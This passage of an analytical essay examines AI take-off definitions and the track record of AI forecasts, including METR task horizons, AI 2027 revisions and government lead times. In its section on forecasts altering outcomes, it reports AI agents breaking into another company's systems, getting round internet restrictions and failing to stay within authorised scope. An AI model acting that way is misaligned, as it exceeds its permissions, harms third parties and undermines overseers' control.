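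Few of the people invited to the survey completed it. The economists who did were younger and less often cited than those who didn't, though reweighting the answers for experience and location made little difference. The survey also closed before most of the events of 2026. METR's estimates suggest that by the time it closed, the best models had roughly reached the slow scenario's standard for programming, nearly five years before the date in the question, although METR's tasks are tidier than real freelance jobs.

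Economists are less confident than their median forecasts suggest. The Decoder reports that over 200 economists and AI researchers have signed a statement warning that AI could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" in far less time. One signatory, Daron Acemoglu, estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term.

### Is this a soft take-off?

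Fast progress in laboratories with slow effects outside them doesn't yet count as a take-off under Christiano's definition, because economic growth has not sped up. It could count under Davidson's capability-based definition, but only once AI has reached his 20% mark. Revenue and adoption figures can't show whether it has.

Slow diffusion could even make the take-off more abrupt, because it keeps growth low while AI is relatively weak. If much stronger AI then overcame the barriers to adoption, as the AI Futures Project expects, growth would jump from a low base, and the take-off would count as fast by Christiano's test. If the barriers held, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the economy would change gradually however quickly the laboratories advanced. Both sides predict the ordinary growth seen in 2026, so we can't use that year's figures to tell which is right.

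The delay gives people time to deal with effects that depend on wide adoption, such as job losses. It gives much less protection from dangers that arise inside a laboratory, where a system could become hard to control before most firms have bought it. Calling the present situation a soft take-off is therefore premature, because the economic effects, though gentle so far, would also be gentle shortly before a hard take-off.

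## How well have forecasts of AI progress done?

Anyone who wants to know which kind of take-off is coming has to rely partly on forecasts. Enough forecasts of AI progress have now reached their target dates to show how accurate they have been.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply. About 70% of the events she calls 70% likely should happen. But good forecasts need more than calibration. If one company in five fails within a year, a person who gives every company a 20% chance of failing is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which companies are more likely to fail.

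The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where *p* is the probability given to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, and answering 20% for every company in the example scores 0.16. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model 0.101. A person would get those scores by giving the right answer a probability of 72% or 68% every time.

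One way to judge a numerical forecast, such as a predicted test score, is to compare its error with that of a simple baseline, which might assume that nothing changes or that the recent trend continues. A forecast that doesn't beat the baseline has added nothing, even if it was close to the actual result.

A single missed forecast is only weak evidence that a forecaster is overconfident. A well-calibrated forecaster's 90% forecasts should still be wrong one time in ten. If an overconfident forecaster's 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time, a miss is three times as likely from that forecaster as from the well-calibrated one. Three independent misses in a row would be 27 times as likely. But misses about AI are rarely independent, because one surprise in the underlying trend can make a dozen test scores exceed their forecasts at once.

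A small lead is also weak evidence that one team forecasts better than another. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of AI systems by 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart about 94% of the time.

### Test scores and mathematics

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, company staff, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters about AI. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute concluded from scores published after the survey closed that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent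 AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, though that figure may include easier problems.

Todd sat on the panel himself and has compared several of its forecasts, and some from elsewhere, with what happened:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
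| Task horizon at 80% success (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All four forecasts were too low. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most, and he thought the task horizon was on track to reach about 6 hours by December, twice what most people expected.

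Someone who had extended the faster trend seen since 2024 would have beaten most of the panel, because that trend continued. In early 2025 forecasters didn't know whether it would last, and Todd says that his own early forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The two trends diverge quickly. In the 16 months from August 2025 to the end of 2026, a task horizon that doubles every seven months grows about fivefold, while one that doubles every four months grows sixteenfold.

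The institute had seen similar errors in a tournament it held in 2022. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. The superforecasters' skill in geopolitics evidently didn't carry over to AI. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead.

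Almost everyone also underestimated AI's progress in research mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would not solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven, each with a million-dollar prize) until about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

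In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof. Even if the proof fails, the hundreds of lesser results published in October came far sooner than these forecasts suggested. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress when he made his forecast in July 2025, and that Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

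Forecasters may even have underestimated how soon AI would match them at forecasting. According to the institute's summary of its February 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on the institute's test by 2028. Hindustan Times reports that by July, an analysis by the institute suggested AI had already matched them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the full survey report differs greatly from the summary, so this case is weaker than the others.

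Expert panels have a poor record of forecasting AI test scores because they keep guessing too low. People who extended the recent trend have done well.

### Effects on society

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and they were right. But predicting no change is the obvious baseline, so being right shows little skill. The forecasts that matter for a take-off cover growth in later decades, so nobody can score them yet.

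The best-known long-range forecast of AI is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that most of its technical claims held up. Kokotajlo expected text predictors to become chatbots and then agents, and he expected AI assistants to be everywhere by 2026. At least one of his technical dates was too cautious. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that it first did so in 2022. Forecasts about politics and culture have gone worse than technical ones.

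His social forecasts mostly failed. He expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, each with its own technology. The split did not happen, and he now says the propaganda fell short of what he had feared. He and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and Nardo sees the same pattern there. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories together under central control by mid-2026, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete with one another.

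This evidence comes from one forecaster and his team, so it doesn't rule out that someone else could have done better. But the method that worked for test scores, extending a line on a graph, has no obvious equivalent for predicting how a government or the public will react.

### Dates for general AI

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have a much shorter record, because most of the dates haven't come yet. Most of the predictions that have come due were too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had resolved five predictions by September, and only the one about the Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year,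 and Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code.

Only one of the five predictions succeeded, but the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions it can find, and these tend to be bold. Even with a fair selection, one success in five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

Some forecasts also missed only narrowly. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes an Anthropic executive who said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, but Anthropic's own figure for May was over 80%. Todd suggests that what AI company leaders predicted within six months has tended to take six to 18 months. That makes them too optimistic, but closer than the superforecasters. Hinton's forecast missed by much more, since hospitals still employ radiologists years after his deadline.

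A bigger test is Anthropic's forecast, which is now coming due. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical. Todd thinks AI has arguably passed human level in mathematics, but the forecast covers most fields, including biology and engineering.

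Larger groups give later dates, and not all of these dates have moved earlier. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and July 2026, to August 2028. A single system must pass a fixed set of tests to count, so one awkward test can push the date back while AI improves quickly elsewhere. Metaculus's date for a stronger kind of general AI was October 2032. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, using a demanding definition and assuming it arrives this century.

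Those dates span more than two decades, so most of these forecasters will turn out to be badly wrong, but the record is too short to show which ones.

### How one team changed its mind

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has published more of its revisions than most forecasters. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. This was never the team's median forecast. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-authors' were later. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timeline, expected superhuman AI programmers to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

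The team first moved its forecast later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of programming three to five years later than the earlier model had, mainly because the team now expected less help from AI before automation was complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained of substantial errors in news reports about the change.

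Two months later the team graded the scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). For each quantity forecast for 2025, they compared the real pace of progress with the scenario's, and they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. The scenario came out in April 2025, 21 months before its take-off begins and 33 months before it ends. Dividing both by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, which moves the take-off to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July 2026 they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, which would bring the dates forward to between August 2027 and the end of 2028.

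Lifland and Kokotajlo reached their grade by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they think this is a worse guide. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, found that the scenario's forecasts for that summer had come true about a month late, but noted that these were the easiest to check.

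Progress fell furthest short of the scenario in how much AI speeds up programmers, which is the quantity that matters most to a take-off. Second Thoughts points out that this speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that data centres and test scores had pulled the average up. AI Futures Project replied that the scenario had started from too high a figure, because METR had not yet published its experiment in which AI slowed programmers down. Revenue, by contrast, has exceeded the prediction. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion.

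In April 2026 the team moved its forecast earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two main reasons. New models had kept to METR's fast trend, so the team cut its estimate of the task horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the task horizon he thought AI would need to automate programming from three years to one. If the horizon doubled every four months, this change alone would bring the forecast date forward by about six months.

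Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates only slightly in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they said that better methods had made them "somewhat more confident".

Within a week of METR publishing its report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. Zvi quotes Eli Lifland as saying his median had been about 2030.

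| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | AI automates programming | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AI automates programming | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before METR's report | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The team inferred from METR's findings that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise. Kokotajlo's version of the model, the team's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

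To make a new forecast, the team ran the old model many times with different settings and kept only the runs in which the speed-up reached 1.7 by November. The median date in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates were later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs that passed the first filter. This procedure is risky because it relies on a small fraction of runs from a model that had just been badly wrong, and Lifland and colleagues could not say with any confidence why.

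They therefore tried simpler methods too. One extrapolated the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose good ideas and experiments, and gave July or September 2027. Another extrapolated staff estimates of how much AI helps them and gave mid-2028. The agreement offers limited reassurance because most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, and some start from the heavily redacted METR report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that the report "is missing too much".

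### Failure or proper updating?

Good forecasting sometimes requires a large revision. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will automate research in 2027, and then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false. She should raise her probability to about 71%. METR's report was new evidence of this kind, because it drew on figures that outsiders had never seen.

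Zvi, by contrast, made only minor changes after the report, and argues that many of those who made major ones should have made them months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly said that AI was speeding up their research, and six weeks before METR reported, Anthropic had published an estimate that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times. Zvi was surprised that METR and others hadn't expected it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. He had pushed back his AGI dates in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) because he saw no unusually fast progress that year.

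One way to test Zvi's charge is to look at the direction of successive revisions. A forecaster who uses all the evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way her next revision will go, because if she could, she should make it now. Repeated revisions in the same direction therefore suggest that a forecaster is updating too slowly. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast later once and then earlier three times. If each direction were equally likely, three moves in a row towards earlier dates would happen by chance one time in eight, so this run isn't enough to show that the project updates too slowly.

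The August forecast is harder to defend. The team became more confident just before an event that even its most aggressive model gave less than a 1 in 25 chance. That could be bad luck, or the forecast may not have missed at all. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times the old pace, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which is inside Greenblatt's range. But if METR's central estimate is right, the August forecast probably had too narrow a range as well as too late a date. The November forecast moves the date a long way with no explanation of what was wrong with the model, so its range could be too narrow as well.

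The forecast may also be hard to score because the team assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If companies or governments do, and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. The filtered model can be tested sooner, since half of its probability falls before about the end of February 2027.

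## Does faster change make forecasts less reliable?

Even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave almost no chance to the research speed-up that METR reported less than three months later. Such misses don't necessarily mean that technology now changes too fast for anyone to forecast. People who believe it does may mean that prediction fails altogether past a certain point, or only that the next few years have become impossible to foresee.

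The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the stronger claim in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that technology would soon create minds more intelligent than ours, and called this event the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reasoned that other animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine what would happen if they tried something. Superhuman minds, in his view, would bring another change of that size. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations soon led to things they could not imagine.

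The weaker claim, that faster change makes forecasts less reliable, doesn't depend on AI being superhuman. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl came close to making it in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which explained in October 2025 why the International AI Safety Report needed an early update. But they also described AI's abilities as advancing "quickly and steadily". By their figures, the task horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, doubling roughly every four months. Progress like that puts an annual report out of date without making the next year's progress hard to predict.

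### Fast but predictable

A steady exponential can be very fast and still be easy to extrapolate, since a forecaster needs only its present level and doubling time. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, was fast and easy to extrapolate for decades. Slow change can be very hard to predict. The two sides of a geological fault may move past each other by only a few centimetres a year, yet nobody can say when the next large earthquake will come.

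Vinge's warning about an unforeseeable future rests on an ordinary forecast made decades ahead. He wrote that computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve", and largely on that basis he expected superhuman intelligence within 30 years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, so at the end of 2026 the forecast still has four years to come true. He also described how the forecast might fail, with hardware levelling off in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the design of ever more complex chips.

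Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, says that policymakers should watch the slope of METR's curve more than AI's current position on it. If the trend continues, Fox argues, it hardly matters whether a model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16. The formula for steady growth shows why. If the horizon is $H_0$ today and doubles every *D* days, then after *T* days

$$\log_2 H = \log_2 H_0 + \frac{T}{D}$$

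An error in $H_0$ shifts the forecast by the same number of doublings at every date, while the effect of an error in the growth rate increases over time. Starting from 16 hours instead of 12 adds about 0.4 of a doubling. Using a doubling time of 89 days instead of 131 adds 1.3 doublings a year, so it makes the larger difference within four months.

Fox is right about a gap that small, but the uncertainty about the present level is larger. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned 3.7 doublings, and disagreement about the slope would take almost three years to produce a difference that large.

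### What speed does change

Forecast range is how far ahead a forecast still does better than a simple guess. If a method stays good for *k* doublings, its range in calendar time is

$$\text{forecast range} = k \times D$$

A forecasting method that stays reliable for six doublings would work for 12 years on a quantity that doubles every two years. If the quantity doubled every 196, 131 or 89 days, the method would work for 3.2, 2.2 or 1.5 years, respectively.

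This formula assumes that errors build up with each doubling rather than each year. That is reasonable where the trend bends because a technique has stopped producing gains or because AI has become good enough to do research, since both depend mainly on how far the technology has advanced. It is less reasonable for wars and elections, whose timing doesn't depend on AI progress.

Nobody knows what *k* is for AI. The task horizon grew from about two seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 14 doublings, but the trend steepened during that period. Epoch AI tested which curves best predicted later results, but only up to 12 months ahead, which is less than three doublings at a doubling time of 131 days.

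Forecasts based on METR's three doubling times, which cover models since 2019, since 2023 and since 2024, diverge quickly. Each row below starts from a horizon of 12 hours.

| Doubling time | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 23 hours | 44 hours | 160 hours (13 times) |
| 131 days | 32 hours | 83 hours | 570 hours (48 times) |
| 89 days | 50 hours | 210 hours | 3,500 hours (about 300 times) |

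The highest forecast is about twice the lowest after six months and 22 times the lowest after two years. By then, the forecasts range from one month to nearly two years of skilled work.

Faster growth makes it harder to forecast what AI will be able to do on a given date, but it can narrow the range of dates on which AI will reach a given level. Suppose a milestone is six doublings away, give or take two. At a doubling time of 196 days, it will arrive in 2.1 to 4.3 years, a window of more than two years. At 89 days, it will arrive in one to two years, a window of about one year.

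### Errors that faster growth makes larger

Small errors in the growth rate matter more when growth is fast. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for its 131-day doubling time. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 110-fold at the fast end of that interval and 23-fold at the slow end. METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure, and the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on its older set of tasks. Using 109 days instead of 89 would cut the two-year forecast by almost two thirds.

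If AI improved a tenth as fast, the same disagreement would hardly matter. The three doubling times would be 1,960, 1,310 and 890 days, and after two years the horizon would have grown by a factor of 1.3, 1.5 or 1.8.

The shape of the curve is uncertain too. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that people strongly disagree about whether the task horizon grows faster than exponentially, and that this can lead to "vastly different predictions". Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If every later doubling takes the same time, the horizon grows 8-fold in one year and 64-fold in two. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it grows about 10-fold in one year and 400-fold in two. If each takes 15% less, it grows 13-fold in one year and 18,000-fold in two. The three paths are hard to tell apart after a year of noisy measurements, but after two years the horizon on the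 fastest path is about 280 times as long as on the slowest.

#### A change of regime

A trend can also break because something new starts to drive it. Reasoning models seem to have broken the trend this way in 2024, and AI's growing role in research may have done so again in 2026. Lifland and colleagues called the acceleration METR found "very unexpected", and calculated that it put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones. Whether that is right depends on the feedback exponents, which nobody has measured well.

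Such a change is hard to recognise while it is happening. When Claude Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the trend in April, Todd considered four explanations. The jump could have come from chance, a model about five times larger, a general skill at long tasks that would keep improving, or AI making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. If it was chance, the next models should have fallen back towards the trend, and if it came from size, the step up should have happened only once. The other two explanations implied that the acceleration would continue. Todd could not rule any of them out. By November METR was attributing most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, though it had seen newer models and private data.

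Speed only partly causes this kind of error. Even if AI improved slowly, it would eventually become good enough to take over research, and the old trend would break then too. But faster growth brings that point closer and leaves forecasters fewer years of data from before and after the break.

#### Tests that stop measuring

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out in 2025 that nobody could forecast test scores for the AI of 2027, because tests hard enough for it did not exist. Scores on old tests also don't help much in predicting scores on new ones. In 2013, someone might have extrapolated speech-recognition scores to 2015, but those scores would not have shown that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

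METR's task horizon was meant to solve this by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, but that scale also has an upper limit. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump in Mythos Preview's score on a capabilities index into 2.86 doublings of the task horizon, from 12 hours to 87. METR's own tests, which become unreliable above 16 hours, showed only that the horizon was at least that long. The two figures are more than two doublings apart, and the tests could not show which was closer to the true horizon.

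Experiments can also become less reliable as AI becomes more useful. In February, METR (2026) reported that its new study of how much AI speeds up programmers had become unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

The refusals probably make the measured benefit too small. If five of ten developers work 1.2 times as fast with AI and the other five work twice as fast, the average is 1.6. If four of the five who gain most refuse to join, the study will report an average of about 1.3.

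Faster progress causes much of this problem. A test that can measure horizons from 15 minutes to 16 hours covers six doublings, so it lasts over three years if horizons double every 196 days, but only a year and a half if they double every 89 days. Writing its replacement takes the same time in both cases. Sarma and colleagues say that leading tests often reach their ceiling within two years of release.

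Slower progress would not fix every weakness in forecasts, though, because a test can measure the wrong thing even when scores still have plenty of room to rise. By 2018, language models beat people on one reading-comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. According to Naam, today's forecasts imply that by 2027 AI should complete tasks lasting years, far beyond what it manages in real work.

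### Errors that slow progress would leave in place

A few companies hold much of the evidence about AI's growth rate. The public did not learn until 5 November that METR had judged that Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July. Companies would keep secrets even if AI improved slowly, because they have competitors. The Indian Express notes that METR's data included an unreleased model from as far back as 2022.

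A given delay matters more when change is faster. The 113 days between July and November are about 0.6 of a doubling at the 196-day rate and 1.3 doublings at the 89-day rate. Faster change may also make companies more secretive. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic defended its cuts to METR's report partly by arguing that the details could help others go faster.

Somebody already has the missing facts in this case, unlike in the one Vinge described. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. More access could improve forecasts without slowing AI, though METR's researchers changed their minds about bottlenecks several times even after seeing the private data.

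Some disagreement comes from how people ask the question. Sarma and colleagues report that changing the wording can move the dates experts predict for general AI by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. They also find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

#### Unforeseen uses

A forecaster can predict a technology's power and still miss what people will do with it. In 1995, someone could have used Moore's law to estimate how many transistors a chip would have in 2010, but could not have predicted from that estimate that people would carry those chips in their pockets and use them for social media.

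Coding agents are a recent example. In April, the AI Futures Project thought the real world might have changed even more than the task horizon, because coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". A slightly higher success rate may suddenly make a model worth using, because checking and repairing its work then takes less time than doing the work oneself. Forecasters could not tell from the trend line alone when that would happen.

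Even if AI progressed slowly, its uses would surprise people, as electricity's did. Faster progress gives society less time to notice one use before the next arrives.

#### Forecasts that alter what they predict

A forecast can change the future by prompting people to act on it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach "critical", the highest danger level on its scale for hacking ability. Reuters reported that the company then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Despite this response to its own forecast, OpenAI classified Astra as critical on 1 September. It began releasing a restricted version two days later.

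OpenAI's other pauses that year were responses to incidents as much as to forecasts. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had suspended part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India. Later that month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

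A forecast in August that the public would be using GPT-6.1 Astra by the end of October would have been wrong, even though OpenAI had built the model. A forecast of what AI can do can therefore be right when a forecast of what companies will release is wrong, and trends in test scores mainly help with the first kind.

The forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 could also delay that arrival. Zvi quotes Lifland and colleagues as saying, in their update containing the forecast, that it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow development if the date is right. Following their advice would push the date back.

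Forecasts can also help make themselves true. Chip companies used Moore's law as a target when planning their investments, which helped keep it going. Forecasts can affect outcomes even when change is slow. For example, a warning about a slowly rising river can lead a town to build a wall that prevents the flood.

### How much can anyone still foresee?

The weaker claim is false for AI's test performance over the next year. Starting from 12 hours, the task horizon would reach 40 hours, a working week, in about 11 months at the slowest of METR's three rates and about five months at the fastest. That difference matters, but the range is still very useful to anyone deciding whether to prepare this year or in ten years.

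Two years ahead, the range is much wider, from 160 to 3,500 hours, but it is still informative. Someone who knew nothing about the growth rate would also have to take seriously the possibility that the horizon would still be 12 hours, which the range rules out unless progress almost stops. The range does not cover a stall or a runaway feedback loop, so a careful forecaster would keep some probability for results below 160 hours and above 3,500. She might give the range 70%, for example. Her forecast could then be scored against the outcome, whereas a claim that the future is unforeseeable gives no probabilities to score.

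The weaker claim is closer to the truth for outcomes that depend on people's choices, such as which uses catch on and whether governments intervene. Forecasters have predicted these less accurately than test scores, and these outcomes have no doubling time. But they were hard to predict long before AI improved so quickly, so speed is only part of the explanation.

Vinge's claim is about superhuman intelligence, not speed. He thought that without such intelligence, rapid progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". His essay therefore does not support the claim that fast technological change by itself makes prediction impossible.

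Vinge claims too much, even for a world with superhuman minds. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. Vinge made such predictions himself. He expected competition between countries and companies to defeat any ban on building superhuman minds, and he thought people could still make "best guesses" about what would follow. He was probably right that nobody could foresee the details.

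How soon that limit matters depends on when superhuman AI arrives. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, again assuming nobody slows AI development much. Anyone who accepts those odds should be very unsure what 2029 will look like, mainly because AI may be far more capable by then. The speed of improvement is only an indirect reason. Someone who expects such AI in 2050 has much less reason to doubt a forecast for 2029.

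## Does weak forecasting undermine government planning?

If nobody can say, except within a wide range, what AI will be able to do in 2029, a government may seem to have no basis for deciding today what it will need then. The argument has three premises:

1. Governments need forecasts in order to plan.
2. A forecast has to hold for the policy lead time, which is the time from recognising a problem to a rule or programme taking effect.
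3. AI changes so much within that time that no forecast of it holds.

In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations warns that governments take years to bring in rules while the technology transforms in months. Its example is the European Union's AI Act, which took over three years to pass. This comes close to arguing that government planning fails, but the think tank doesn't conclude that planning is hopeless. It recommends better foresight, including "specific, quantified projections", which would be pointless if no forecast could hold.

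### When does a plan need a forecast?

A forecast matters only if a different forecast would lead to a different decision. Suppose that some preparation costs £1 billion and would save £20 billion if an intelligence explosion happened before 2029. A government should pay for it if the probability *p* of that explosion satisfies

$$p > \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{saving}} = \frac{1}{20}$$

Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%, so both should support the preparation. If it cost £6 billion, the threshold would be 30%, and only Kokotajlo should support it. Governments therefore need good forecasts much more for expensive measures than for cheap ones that could prevent a disaster.

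Some programmes also respond to events even if nobody predicted them. Unemployment benefit reaches more people when more people lose their jobs, whatever the cause. The finance ministry needs a forecast to estimate the cost, but claimants still get their money if the forecast is wrong.

### How long rules take

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act mostly sorted AI systems by purpose, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had no single purpose, so legislators added duties for general-purpose models. Those duties began to apply in August 2025. Most of the duties for "high-risk" uses were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

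American states can move faster. Illinois's governor signed an AI audit law in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. The table compares these lead times with the long-run doubling time of METR's task horizon and the recent one of about four months. The last row is a measure unrelated to AI.

| Measure | Lead time | Doublings at 196 days | Doublings at four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties, from proposal to the earlier start date | 79 months | 12 | 20 |
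| EU general-purpose duties, from ChatGPT's release to start | 32 months | 5 | 8 |
| Illinois audits, from signature to start | About 18 months | 3 | 4 or 5 |
| Britain's pandemic wage subsidy, from announcement to first claims | 1 month | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Epoch AI has tested forecasts of AI ability only up to a year ahead, or three doublings at the recent rate. All three AI laws have lead times of more than a year, and the Illinois figure leaves out the time legislators spent on the bill. So the claim that AI outruns forecasts within the lead time is largely right for laws like these.

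Weak forecasting undermines planning less than it seems to, because a law doesn't always depend on predicting what AI will be able to do. Four or five doublings would raise a 16-hour task horizon to 256 or 512 hours. Illinois's legislators couldn't know what the systems of 2028 would be like, but auditors can examine whatever exists by then. The more serious danger is that the audits will start too late. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before the first audit.

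The EU's high-risk duties are also fairly robust. They require companies to keep records and let people oversee a system's decisions, which makes sense whether the system is weak or strong. Oversight may mean less, though, once a system knows far more than the person checking it. The Commission proposed the postponement mainly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply weren't ready, not because AI was progressing rapidly. But the extra 16 months for most high-risk uses allow time for four more doublings at the recent rate.

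A forecast only has to hold until the last point at which legislators can easily change the rule, not for the whole lead time. The EU, for example, added general-purpose models to its AI Act before passing it. If the Act had passed quickly in its original form, it would have largely missed the most important AI products of the decade.

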